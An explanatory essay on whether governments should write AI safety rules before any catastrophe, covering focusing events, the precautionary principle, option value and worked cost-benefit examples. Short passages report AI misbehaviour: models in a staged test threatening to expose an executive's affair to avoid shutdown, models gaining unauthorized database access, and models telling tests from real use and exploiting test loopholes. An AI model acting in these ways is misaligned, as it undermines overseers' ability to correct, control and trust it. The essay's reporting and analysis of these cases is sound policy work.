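# Writing AI safety rules before the first serious accident

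## What does it mean to write AI safety rules before the first serious accident?

AI safety rules are legal duties that governments place on companies that build or run artificial intelligence systems, to keep those systems from causing grave harm. In most industries, such rules came only after a disaster. The United States Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and governments rebuilt airport security after September 11, 2001. Some legislators are now trying to write AI laws to prevent mass-casualty accidents that have not yet happened, and much of their evidence comes from laboratory tests, staged failures and close calls. The dispute is over whether such evidence can justify a law.

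A *binding rule* is a legal duty backed by a penalty. An *early rule* is a binding rule that a government adopts before the kind of accident it targets has occurred. Liability applies after somebody gets hurt, when the victim or the family sues and a court may order the company to pay. The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful in advance, but it does less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, or when nobody can trace the harm to a particular model. Both seem quite possible for the worst accidents.

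Voluntary commitments do come before the harm, but a company can drop one without being fined. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes both voluntary and binding rules in China. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess their models for safety before release. Regulations from August 2023 require providers of generative AI that could sway public opinion to first register their models and pass a security assessment. Most efforts worldwide are still voluntary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than thirty countries and international bodies, found that twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, while a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices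 into law.

Binding rules come in weaker and stronger forms. A *process rule* requires a company to test, disclose, report or undergo an audit, but doesn't limit what the product may do. A *substantive rule* limits what a company may build, sell or do, or sets a level of safety it must reach. Under *premarket approval*, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. Much of the argument about acting early depends on which of these a person has in mind. In *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, granted that safety testing for AI was unfinished work. But it argued that even worthless tests would be a reason only against substantive rules. Governments could still require analysis and reports, if only to build the evidence for stricter rules.

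Someone must also carry the *burden of proof*, the duty to produce the evidence. Either the developer must show that the product is safe, or the state must show that it is dangerous. The *evidentiary standard* is how strong the evidence must be before a government may adopt a rule or a court will uphold it. The *precautionary principle*, often cited in these disputes, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm, but it does not specify how much evidence is needed to justify acting.

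For AI the evidence comes mainly in three forms, and people often run them together. A *red-team finding* is a failure or a dangerous ability that testers discover by setting out to provoke it. In 2025 several companies tested whether new models could help a novice develop biological weapons. They could not rule it out, according to Bengio and colleagues, and released the models with extra safeguards. (This is an odd sort of finding. The testers did not show that the models could help; they failed to show that the models could not.)

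A *simulated failure* is harmful behaviour by a model in a constructed test where nothing real is at stake. Anthropic, one of the *frontier developers* (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), published a well-known case in June 2025. Its researchers gave models control of an email account at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair.

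A *near-miss* is a real event that could have become an accident but did not. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mentions models that gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The databases were real, but someone still has to argue that such access could have led to a disaster.

### Where the line for a serious accident falls

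A serious accident is one in which an AI system causes mass casualties or very large damage. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* also includes the single-incident condition in its summary of the bill.

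The threshold of fifty people is a choice, and an earlier California Assembly committee analysis of the same bill set it at more than 100. Zhang and colleagues put it at "at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars worth of damage", which they match to the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that also sets policy standards, starts much lower. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) has three levels of harm, "AI incident", "serious AI incident" and "AI disaster", and the lowest includes injury to the health of a single person, according to the wording reproduced by beSpacific, a legal research site. The OECD also uses the term "serious AI hazard" for an event that has not yet led to harm but could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, as the trade association techUK explains in *OECD incident report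 definitions for AI incidents and related terms*. Most of the near-misses that matter here would qualify as serious AI hazards.

By the OECD's measure, the first accident happened years ago. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide and helped him plan it. OpenAI disputes that it caused his death. Other families have brought similar suits.

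None of these deaths comes near California's threshold, and separate deaths can't add up to it because it counts only harm from a single incident. Five hundred suicides in separate homes would be a public health emergency but not a catastrophe under this definition. One can reasonably find that perverse, but the drafters were concerned with an event too large and too quick for courts and regulators to correct as they go.

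That is one reason why many people hold that no AI catastrophe has occurred. The other is that the predicted catastrophes are of a particular kind, such as AI helping amateurs design bioweapons or carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. Engineers can learn a lot about self-driving cars when one fails to stop for a pedestrian, but very little about whether a language model could help someone make a pathogen. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed in late 2024 that nobody had yet seen AI do such things. California's governor had by then vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted strong rules, accepted that the predicted catastrophes had never happened and that nobody therefore had statistics on how likely they were. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues still called catastrophic risks from AI "novel and unprecedented".

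Whether a rule is early depends on the harm it targets. A new rule for driverless cars would come after the first death, but a rule against AI-assisted bioweapons would come before the first death from such a weapon.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues gave the difficulty its usual name, the *evidence dilemma*. AI capabilities change quickly, they write, while evidence about the effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions". Those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The Carnegie group stated the problem in nearly the same terms in November 2026: a premature response risks entrenching ineffective policies, and delay could leave society vulnerable to serious risks. (These are not quite two independent voices. Stephen Clare was a lead writer of the first document and belonged to the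 writing group of the second.)

The word "entrenching", which both groups use, is central to this problem. A bad rule that a legislature drops after a year does only a little harm. The fear on this side of the dilemma is mostly that bad rules will stay, because companies have built departments around them and legislators have moved on. If a government could make its early rules easy to revise, this side of the dilemma would be much weaker.

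For some risks, the conclusive evidence would be the accident itself. Transformer compared this problem to nuclear winter, which nobody wants to learn about first-hand. The Center for AI Policy argued that people can sometimes see a first disaster coming without statistics, citing the geologists who expected Mount St. Helens to erupt in 1980 after more than a century of quiet. The example is weaker than it looks, because Mount St. Helens and many other volcanoes had erupted before, so geologists knew what an eruption was and roughly what the signs were. Researchers are still arguing about what it would mean for a model to escape its developers' control and what the signs would be.

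Waiting also may not improve the data on AI safety the way it does in most fields. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Test results might therefore become less reliable while a government waits.

The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged the evidence robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity. For other risks, especially those that depend on future capabilities, the evidence came from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Nine months later the Carnegie group wrote that previously hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns", and cited models that had found and exploited unknown software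 vulnerabilities. The evidence had grown, mostly in areas where it was already strongest, such as cybersecurity.

The Carnegie group see a partial solution in rules that mainly produce information. They read SB 53 as this kind of law, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check. This seems right as far as it goes, but it assumes that the useful information exists inside the companies and that they will disclose it in a checkable form before the accident happens.

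### Why safety law usually follows disaster

Politicians regularly promise not to wait for a disaster. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote in his message vetoing SB 1047 that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026) describes a bipartisan push in Congress to regulate AI, led by Representative Don Beyer in September 2026. Past experience is not encouraging, and political scientists have spent decades studying why.

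The central idea is the *focusing event*, a crisis that pushes government to act on a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, according to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). Kingdon described three mostly separate streams: problems competing for attention, ready-made policies that still need a problem to solve, and politics, meaning who holds office and what the public will accept. Occasionally the three meet, and for a short time a law becomes possible. Problems rarely reach that point by themselves, because government tends not to act on accumulating statistics until there is a crisis.

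Thomas Birkland, one of DeLeo's co-authors, defined this idea precisely enough for researchers to measure. His potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, the harm falls on a definable place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at virtually the same time. The word "potential" matters because nobody can tell beforehand which events will turn out to be focusing events. The Exxon Valdez spill was one, and it broke a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution. Many disasters don't have that effect. School shootings in the United States repeatedly seize attention but seldom change the law, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. Single events tend to achieve little compared with an accumulation of them, and the opportunity for change ends when media coverage does.

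Under this definition, an event that only reveals the possibility of future harm can count, so a frightening enough AI near-miss could in principle have the same effect as a disaster, without the deaths. Harm that arrives slowly and in many places at once does not fit. DeLeo and colleagues tested the idea on COVID-19 by counting mentions of infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 to 2020. The pandemic dominated both. Yet it was neither sudden nor local, experts had expected something like it, and when they wrote the paper it had not led to robust lessons for similar hazards. Deaths connected with chatbots look more like the pandemic than like an oil spill, because they happen one household at a time.

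All this explains why disasters make policy change possible, but not why change is so hard at other times, when prevention would be cheaper. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for the answer in what voters reward.

They took the roughly 3,100 counties of the United States and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county they added up federal spending in the three years before each election, separating relief (payments after a flood, drought or storm) from preparedness (flood control, earthquake planning and so on). They then estimated an equation which, stripped of extra controls, looks like this:

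vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + error

"Vote share" is the percentage of the vote won by the president's party, and damage and spending are measured as logarithms of dollars per person. The county effect accounts for permanent differences between counties, and the year effect accounts for the national swing. The remaining variation shows whether a county moved towards the president's party when it got more money than usual.

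Relief spending was associated with more votes (coefficient 0.454, standard error 0.133). Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share, or some $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no statistically significant association with votes (coefficient −0.136, standard error 0.104). Federal spending had the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness over the two decades to 2004.

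Neglecting preparedness does harm only if preparedness works, so Healy and Malhotra also estimated its effect. They compared damage in each election cycle with preparedness spending in the previous two cycles, and found that 1 per cent more spending went with about 0.105 per cent less damage. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so a 1 per cent increase in spending saved about $49.4 million and cost about $6.7 million, a saving of roughly $7.37 per dollar within a single cycle. When they included later cycles, assuming 4 per cent interest and a 6 per cent yearly loss of effectiveness, the estimate rose to about $15 per dollar.

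The $15 figure is an average over projects that governments had chosen to fund, presumably the most urgent ones, and Healy and Malhotra say that the next project would return less. More important for AI, floods and hurricanes recur, so economists can compare the damage before and after a levee is built. No one can make that comparison for an accident that has never happened, so the figure should not be applied to AI. The finding about voters may still apply.

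Voters rewarded relief in the final year no more than relief over three years, so short memory alone does not explain their behaviour. A better clue is that they rewarded cheques to individuals but showed no response to relief spent on shared purposes such as clearing debris. (Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to tell whether voters would have rewarded it.) An AI safety rule pays nobody directly, and if it works, the people it protects never find out that they benefited.

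According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, however, Americans value preparedness as highly as relief, and legislators have misjudged them. This can be true even if voters don't reward preparedness at the polls, since a person may want flood defences without knowing which president paid for them. Healy and Malhotra describe a case that fits this explanation. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency ran Project Impact, which gave selected communities $500,000 or $1 million each for preparedness and publicised the work, with local businesses and leaders taking part. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democratic vote held up 1.9 points better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, as the counties may have differed in other ways, but it is some evidence that voters will reward prevention they can see.

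### Are rules written after a crisis better?

If safety law mostly waits for a disaster, the wait may at least have a benefit, because investigators can say what broke after an accident. *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (Bennear, 2017) gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. A bipartisan inquiry found that engineers had designed the levees for "standard" hurricanes and not for the most severe storms. This limit was in a design document before Katrina, but the flood made it obvious to everyone.

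Some laws passed after a crisis do seem to have worked. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 was the American response to the financial crisis, but Congress passed it three months after an explosion in a West Virginia coal mine killed 29 miners. One section requires public companies that own mines to list their safety citations and injuries in their financial reports. Over roughly the next three years, citations fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent, according to research described in Chicago Booth's *Why less regulation isn’t necessarily better*. Congress could have written this disclosure rule years earlier, because it doesn't depend on knowing why that particular mine exploded. The explosion seems to have contributed more to the rule's political support than to its content.

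The first argument against waiting for an accident is that legislators feel they must do something after a crisis, and they often act before anybody has established the cause. Waiting a year for the inquiry would probably produce a better law, but by then the chance to pass one may be gone. Legislatures are also rarely quick to repair laws they passed in a hurry, so bad rules can become entrenched, which is the same worry people have about acting too early. DeLeo and colleagues add that a new statute does not prove that anyone has learned anything; many such laws just send more money to existing programmes. Birkland (2018) likewise urged caution about the appealing idea that events hasten policies that address the real problem.

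Fixation on the last accident is harder to measure, but Healy and Malhotra's spending figures include a fairly stark example. After September 11, the federal government spent heavily on preparing for terrorism, much of it through grants to fire departments. With those grants included, preparedness spending per person more than doubled, from $1.75 in the three years before the 2000 election to $3.55 in the three years before the 2004 election. Without them, spending on floods, hurricanes and earthquakes fell from $1.59 to $0.53 per person. Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, though given the state of the levees, the missing dollar per person probably would not have saved New Orleans.

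Memory of a disaster also fades faster than engineers can build. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began to strengthen the city's levees, with completion due in 1978. The date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina arrived. In late 2006, 30 per cent of the city's residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent of voters there named flood protection as the top concern. (The questions differ a little, but hardly enough to account for that.)

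None of this settles whether late rules are better on average. In *Policy Shock*, a comparative book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues found responses that ranged from cosmetic changes that disguised inaction to real tightening of standards. A comparison with early rules would need cases where governments acted first, but the accidents those rules prevented don't appear in any record. On the available evidence, a disaster reliably makes a law more likely to pass, but it improves the law's content only when someone finds the cause and legislators wait for the findings.

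It also matters that in Kingdon's scheme the policies exist before the event. In January 2005 California's water department warned of a flood crisis in the state's Central Valley, where experts were calling the weak levees a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Katrina flooded New Orleans, some two thousand miles away. In November 2006, 64 per cent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, most of it for the Central Valley. They had learned nothing new about their own levees from Katrina, since engineers had already told them of the danger.

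## When does it make sense to act before harm is proven?

California's engineers knew what would happen when a levee failed, but legislators considering an AI rule often don't know whether the danger exists at all. The rule would impose a definite burden now to protect against something that may never happen. People accept a similar trade when they insure a house, but insurers know roughly how many houses burn down each year, and legislators have no comparable figure for AI.

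### The precautionary principle and its critics

The most famous guide to such decisions is the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong version. Governments adopted the weak version at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, they may not cite scientific uncertainty to put off cost-effective measures against "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. They can still decline to act for other reasons, such as a measure costing too much.

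A group of scholars and activists wrote the strong version in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Under the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment" calls for precautions, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious and the precautions need not be cost-effective. Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. An AI developer would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Every revolutionary technology carries some risk, however, so the most extreme form of the principle would ban transformative AI for the foreseeable future, as Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out. (By transformative they mean AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.)

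The principle's most influential critic, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". Every choice creates some risk, including doing nothing, so the principle forbids regulation as firmly as it forbids the activity. For example, it would forbid nuclear reactors because of their risks, but it would also forbid blocking them, because using other fuels instead causes more air pollution. Winter and Bullock think that overregulation of nuclear energy has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths in this way.

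Sunstein conceded in *The Paralyzing Principle* that the precautionary principle might do some good by drawing attention to neglected problems. But people who find clear guidance in it are usually considering only some of the risks. Sunstein (2005) wrote that many Europeans think strict regulation of genetically modified crops is justified because the crops might do real harm. Many Americans accept the same uncertainty but think strict regulation is unjustified because they expect the benefits to far outweigh the harms.

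In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed requiring precautions to be proportional so that the principle does not contradict itself. A version of the principle that recommends a measure must not also recommend against it, and among the measures that pass this test, those with smaller downsides are better. Applying the principle means deciding how serious a harm must be and how much evidence of it is enough, then holding the precaution's side effects to the same standard. If the evidence that a crop could ruin farmland meets the standard, and the evidence that a ban would cause hunger does not, the principle recommends the ban without contradiction. The European Commission's version from 2000 is similar. According to *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), it applies when the potential harm is serious or irreversible and inaction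 carries a greater risk than proportionate prevention. Winter and Bullock report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI invokes a similar version, which weighs the downsides of regulating against those of not regulating.

Other defenders would apply the principle only to catastrophes, arguing that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, such as human extinction, outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it helps with AI. Powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and research would probably continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it. Sunstein's objection therefore applies to catastrophes too, since either restricting AI or not restricting it could lead to one.

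A subtler defence concerns surprises. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses a regulator who must choose between a well-understood option and one full of "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will underestimate the cost of the unfamiliar option. Precaution wins when the weight on everything nobody has thought of, multiplied by the likely loss there, exceeds the unfamiliar option's advantage in the cases one can list. The crux is whether most surprises really are unpleasant. Winter and Bullock prefer the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. (Both could be true, since a technology can be good on the whole and still surprise people mainly with its side effects.)

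### A worked example

Judging whether a rule is proportionate requires comparing its cost with the harm it might prevent. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and nobody knows whether a certain technology is dangerous. If it is, there is a 1 per cent chance of the catastrophe each year; otherwise there is none. A rule would halve the yearly chance and cost $2 billion a year whether or not the technology is dangerous.

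If the technology is dangerous, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, and the rule saves half of that. Writing *p* for the probability that the technology is dangerous, the rule's yearly value is:

net gain = *p* × $5 billion − $2 billion

The rule's average net benefit is positive only if *p*, the probability that the technology is dangerous, exceeds 40 per cent. A legislator who thinks the technology is probably harmless can therefore still have good reason to vote for the rule. One who puts the probability of danger at 10 per cent should vote against it, because the rule would lose $1.5 billion a year on average.

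Now suppose this sceptical legislator hears of a red-team finding that is nine times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. For instance, testers might get such a result with 90 per cent of dangerous technologies and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 100 would be dangerous and would produce 90 findings, and the 900 harmless ones would also produce 90. Half of all findings would come from dangerous technologies, so the legislator should now put the danger at 50 per cent and vote for the rule, even though no one has been hurt and the danger is still unproven.

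This conclusion is fairly sensitive to its assumptions. If the finding were only five times as likely if the danger were real, the probability of danger would rise to 36 per cent, still too low to justify the rule. A legislator who started at 1 per cent would reach only 8 per cent after the original finding. Two reasonable people can therefore update correctly on the same test result and vote in opposite ways.

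The example so far covers a single year. Suppose instead that the government is planning for five years and will learn at the end of the first whether the technology is dangerous. It can pass a rule that stays in force for all five years, wait a year and pass the rule only if the danger proves real, or pass the rule now and repeal it after a year if the technology proves harmless. The expected net gains are:

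| Probability of danger | Rule fixed for five years | Wait one year | Rule now, with repeal possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$7.5 billion | $1.2 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | $6 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 90% | $12.5 billion | $10.8 billion | $13.3 billion |

If the chance of real danger is 50 per cent, the fixed rule gains $0.5 billion a year for five years, or $2.5 billion in total. Waiting gains nothing in the first year. After that, there is a 50 per cent chance that the government finds real danger and passes a rule worth $3 billion a year for four years, so the expected gain is $6 billion. The repealable rule has the same expected gain plus $0.5 billion from the first year, for a total of $6.5 billion.

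These figures leave out interest. They are calculated as if repeal were free, a new rule worked at once and a second catastrophe cost as much as the first. The most important assumption is that the government can learn the truth without an accident, through better tests or research. If it could learn of the danger only from a catastrophe, waiting would be worth about $0.15 billion instead of $6 billion, and even the fixed rule would be far better than waiting. A year without a catastrophe would teach the government almost nothing, because the yearly chance of one is only 1 per cent even if the danger is real. Such a year would lower the probability of danger from 50 per cent to 49.7 per cent.

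### The value of keeping a choice open

In the 50 per cent row of the table, being able to repeal the rule is worth $4 billion. Economists call this *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974 for the development of natural areas. A government that builds on a wilderness can't restore it if people later learn that they value it more than they thought, whereas waiting leaves both choices open. Even a government that is indifferent to risk should therefore require the expected gains from building to exceed the losses by some margin before it builds. Claude Henry published much the same result that year.

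There is a case for caution when an AI system would be hard to withdraw. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one after publishing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download.

But the argument also implies that a legislature should want more evidence before it passes a law that is harder to repeal. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes tend to last, and that governments have been bad at predicting technology. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress had passed it. In the worked example, a fixed rule beats waiting only if the probability of danger exceeds 77 per cent, while a rule that the government can freely repeal beats waiting above 40 per cent.

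But repeal has to be reliable. At 50 per cent, the repealable rule beats waiting by only $0.5 billion, while failing to repeal a needless rule wastes $8 billion over the next four years. The early rule therefore comes out ahead only if repeal succeeds at least seven times in eight. Writing an expiry date into the law is one way to improve those odds.

Waiting has a similar weakness, because its $6 billion depends on the legislature acting promptly once it learns of the danger. If the chance of that is below about 42 per cent, even the fixed rule is better. The chance could well be that low, since legislatures often need a disaster before they act.

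To deal with this, Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid strict rules for now but prepare to regulate by hiring experts, securing access to information and giving regulators flexible legal powers. These preparations take years, so a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. In the worked example, raising the chance of a prompt response from 50 per cent to certainty would be worth $3 billion. The proposal is attractive, but it still leaves the public unprotected in the first year.

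### How fast should a risky technology spread?

The example takes the use of the technology as given, though governments can also influence how quickly it spreads. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. With some probability, the new technology will turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Only some sectors can then switch back. The damage comes from misusing the technology's abilities, so it grows as they do. As long as no disaster occurs, society becomes more confident that none will.

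In simplified form, a sector should switch to the new technology when:

current gain > probability of danger × rate at which disaster strikes if the danger is real × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

The chance of being stuck multiplies everything on the right-hand side. If every sector could switch back at once, that side would be zero and there would be no reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman assume no risk aversion, so all the caution in their model comes from irreversibility, as it does in Arrow and Fisher's.

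For an illustration they set the probability of danger at 20 per cent and the expected time to a disaster, if the danger is real, at twenty years. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck, with damage of one to five times their output. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about forty years. If it improves by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost sixty. This looks backwards, but faster improvement also means greater damage. It makes the distant future so valuable, too, that a short delay matters less. (When the damage is small compared with the sector's output, faster improvement favours faster adoption, as one would expect.)

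Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that separate taxes for each sector could correct this. A cruder policy that also helps is to ban the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk looks low enough.

The figures of forty and sixty years are not forecasts. Much of the delay comes from slow learning. With these numbers, twenty years without a disaster lower the probability of danger only from 20 to about 8 per cent. The model also suits gradual harms better than sudden ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that can't give up language models after discovering that the models harm learning. In a pandemic, switching back would come too late for the people already infected, so nearly all of the harm would have to count as irreversible.

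Their model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning", and showed that the advice can reverse without it. In Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, wider use makes it likelier that a hidden harm comes to light. There are two periods. If everybody adopts AI in the first and can abandon it in the second, the expected value is:

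*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

Here *b* is the benefit in each period, *d* the damage if AI is harmful, *μ* the probability that it is, and *δ* the weight on the second period. Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage 2, the probability of harm 60 per cent and the weight 0.9. The first period loses 0.2 on average. But society learns during that period whether AI is harmful and continues only if it is safe, so the second period adds 0.36 on average. Adoption is therefore worthwhile even though harm is more likely than not. With these numbers, it stays worthwhile up to a harm probability of about 66 per cent. If society learned nothing in the first period, the limit would be 50 per cent.

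Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects AI to be beneficial should slow adoption, while a pessimistic planner may want some early use to gain information.

Whether it makes sense to act before harm is proven depends largely on the kind of harm. Gans's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in *Economic Policy*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. That seems right, because they depend on how millions of people react. Society can also survive a bad first period of misinformation and change course. Gans is mostly concerned with these more familiar harms, but learning about AI-assisted pandemics through use would mean learning from the deaths. The case for delaying deployment is therefore stronger for serious accidents, provided that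 laboratory tests can reveal the danger. A small trial is sometimes a good compromise. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studied what Gans describes as beta testing, which yields information with hardly any adoption.

In a separate paper, Gans found that in many scenarios, legal liability after harm works better than restrictions in advance. Liability is unlikely to work better for a $1 trillion catastrophe, since few companies could pay the damages.

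### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

All these calculations need numbers that nobody can look up. If the yearly chance of catastrophe in the worked example were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the rule would save at most $0.5 billion a year, which is less than it costs. If the chance were 10 per cent, the rule would save more than it costs whenever the probability of danger exceeded 4 per cent.

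Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 per cent. The upper end of the experts' range was at least a hundred times the lower end of the forecasters'. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports these figures and concludes that governments should not rely on such estimates.

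Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but extinction by AI has no comparable past cases. Nobody has observed a huge asteroid impact either, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor find no such theory for AI, so estimates of extinction risk rest only on personal judgement. They also argue that a forecaster's record on elections or wars can't show skill at predicting something so different.

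Narayanan and Kapoor are especially worried about overestimates, because these would barely show in a forecaster's record. If one of two otherwise perfect forecasters never gave a probability below 1 per cent, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better under one common scoring method, and around a trillion under another. Underestimates can be penalised very heavily under the first method, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that an unsure forecaster has reason to err on the high side. They also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI forecasting.

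Their conclusion is partly about legitimacy. A state that limits people's freedom should be able to justify doing so to those who disagree, and a guess expressed as a percentage is not a justification. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied that probabilities for rare or unique events can still be useful for policy. According to a forum summary of the paper, one reason is that they make forecasters accountable, since others can check who has been right about AI progress. That works for forecasts of progress, but it does little to test forecasts of extinction.

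Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker against rules aimed at smaller accidents. California's damage threshold is $1 billion, and some events of that size have closer precedents. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that cyber intrusions, for instance, are common enough to yield statistics.

A reader commented below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If the probabilities are unknowable, how can they be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk? Narayanan and Kapoor hold that anyone who wants to restrict freedom must supply the evidence. This is a position on the burden of proof, not a finding about AI, and the Wingspread group took the opposite position.

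Instead of using a single probability, Lohn would ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't. If you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, the evidence for a star covers one side in six, the evidence against it covers two, and the other three are unknown. Similarly, someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent might have solid evidence for that figure or almost none. A legislator should care about the difference, because research can reduce ignorance and waiting is worth more when there is something to learn.

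Estimates of possible harm can also be improved. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) worry about harms that nobody has imagined, and about the "Lucretius problem", the habit of treating the worst event in memory as the worst that can happen. The United States already has insurers estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues would have one team write equally detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and a separate group of underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. In their model, an analyst who relies on past events and notices only a quarter of the imagined risks misses three quarters of the expected loss from them. But that loss is the underwriters' own estimate, and the model doesn't show that the estimate is right.

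Carpenter and colleagues also consider the opposite error, in which a frightening story inflates the estimates until a regulator bans or delays AI without good reason. Separating the storytellers from the underwriters should help, because the underwriters are free to call a vivid story very unlikely. But the mathematical argument assumes that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined calamity grows. That is doubtful for events that have never happened, because there are no insurance claims to correct their estimates.

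Even a government that ignores risks with low or uncertain probabilities has to estimate which risks fall below its cutoff. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, for example, leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor do accept policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Few rules cost nothing, but a cheap rule comes close to meeting this test. If the rule in the worked example cost $20 million a year instead of $2 billion, its benefits would exceed its cost at any probability of danger above 0.4 per cent. Disagreement about probabilities therefore matters much less for a cheap reporting duty than for a ban, provided the duty reduces the risk.

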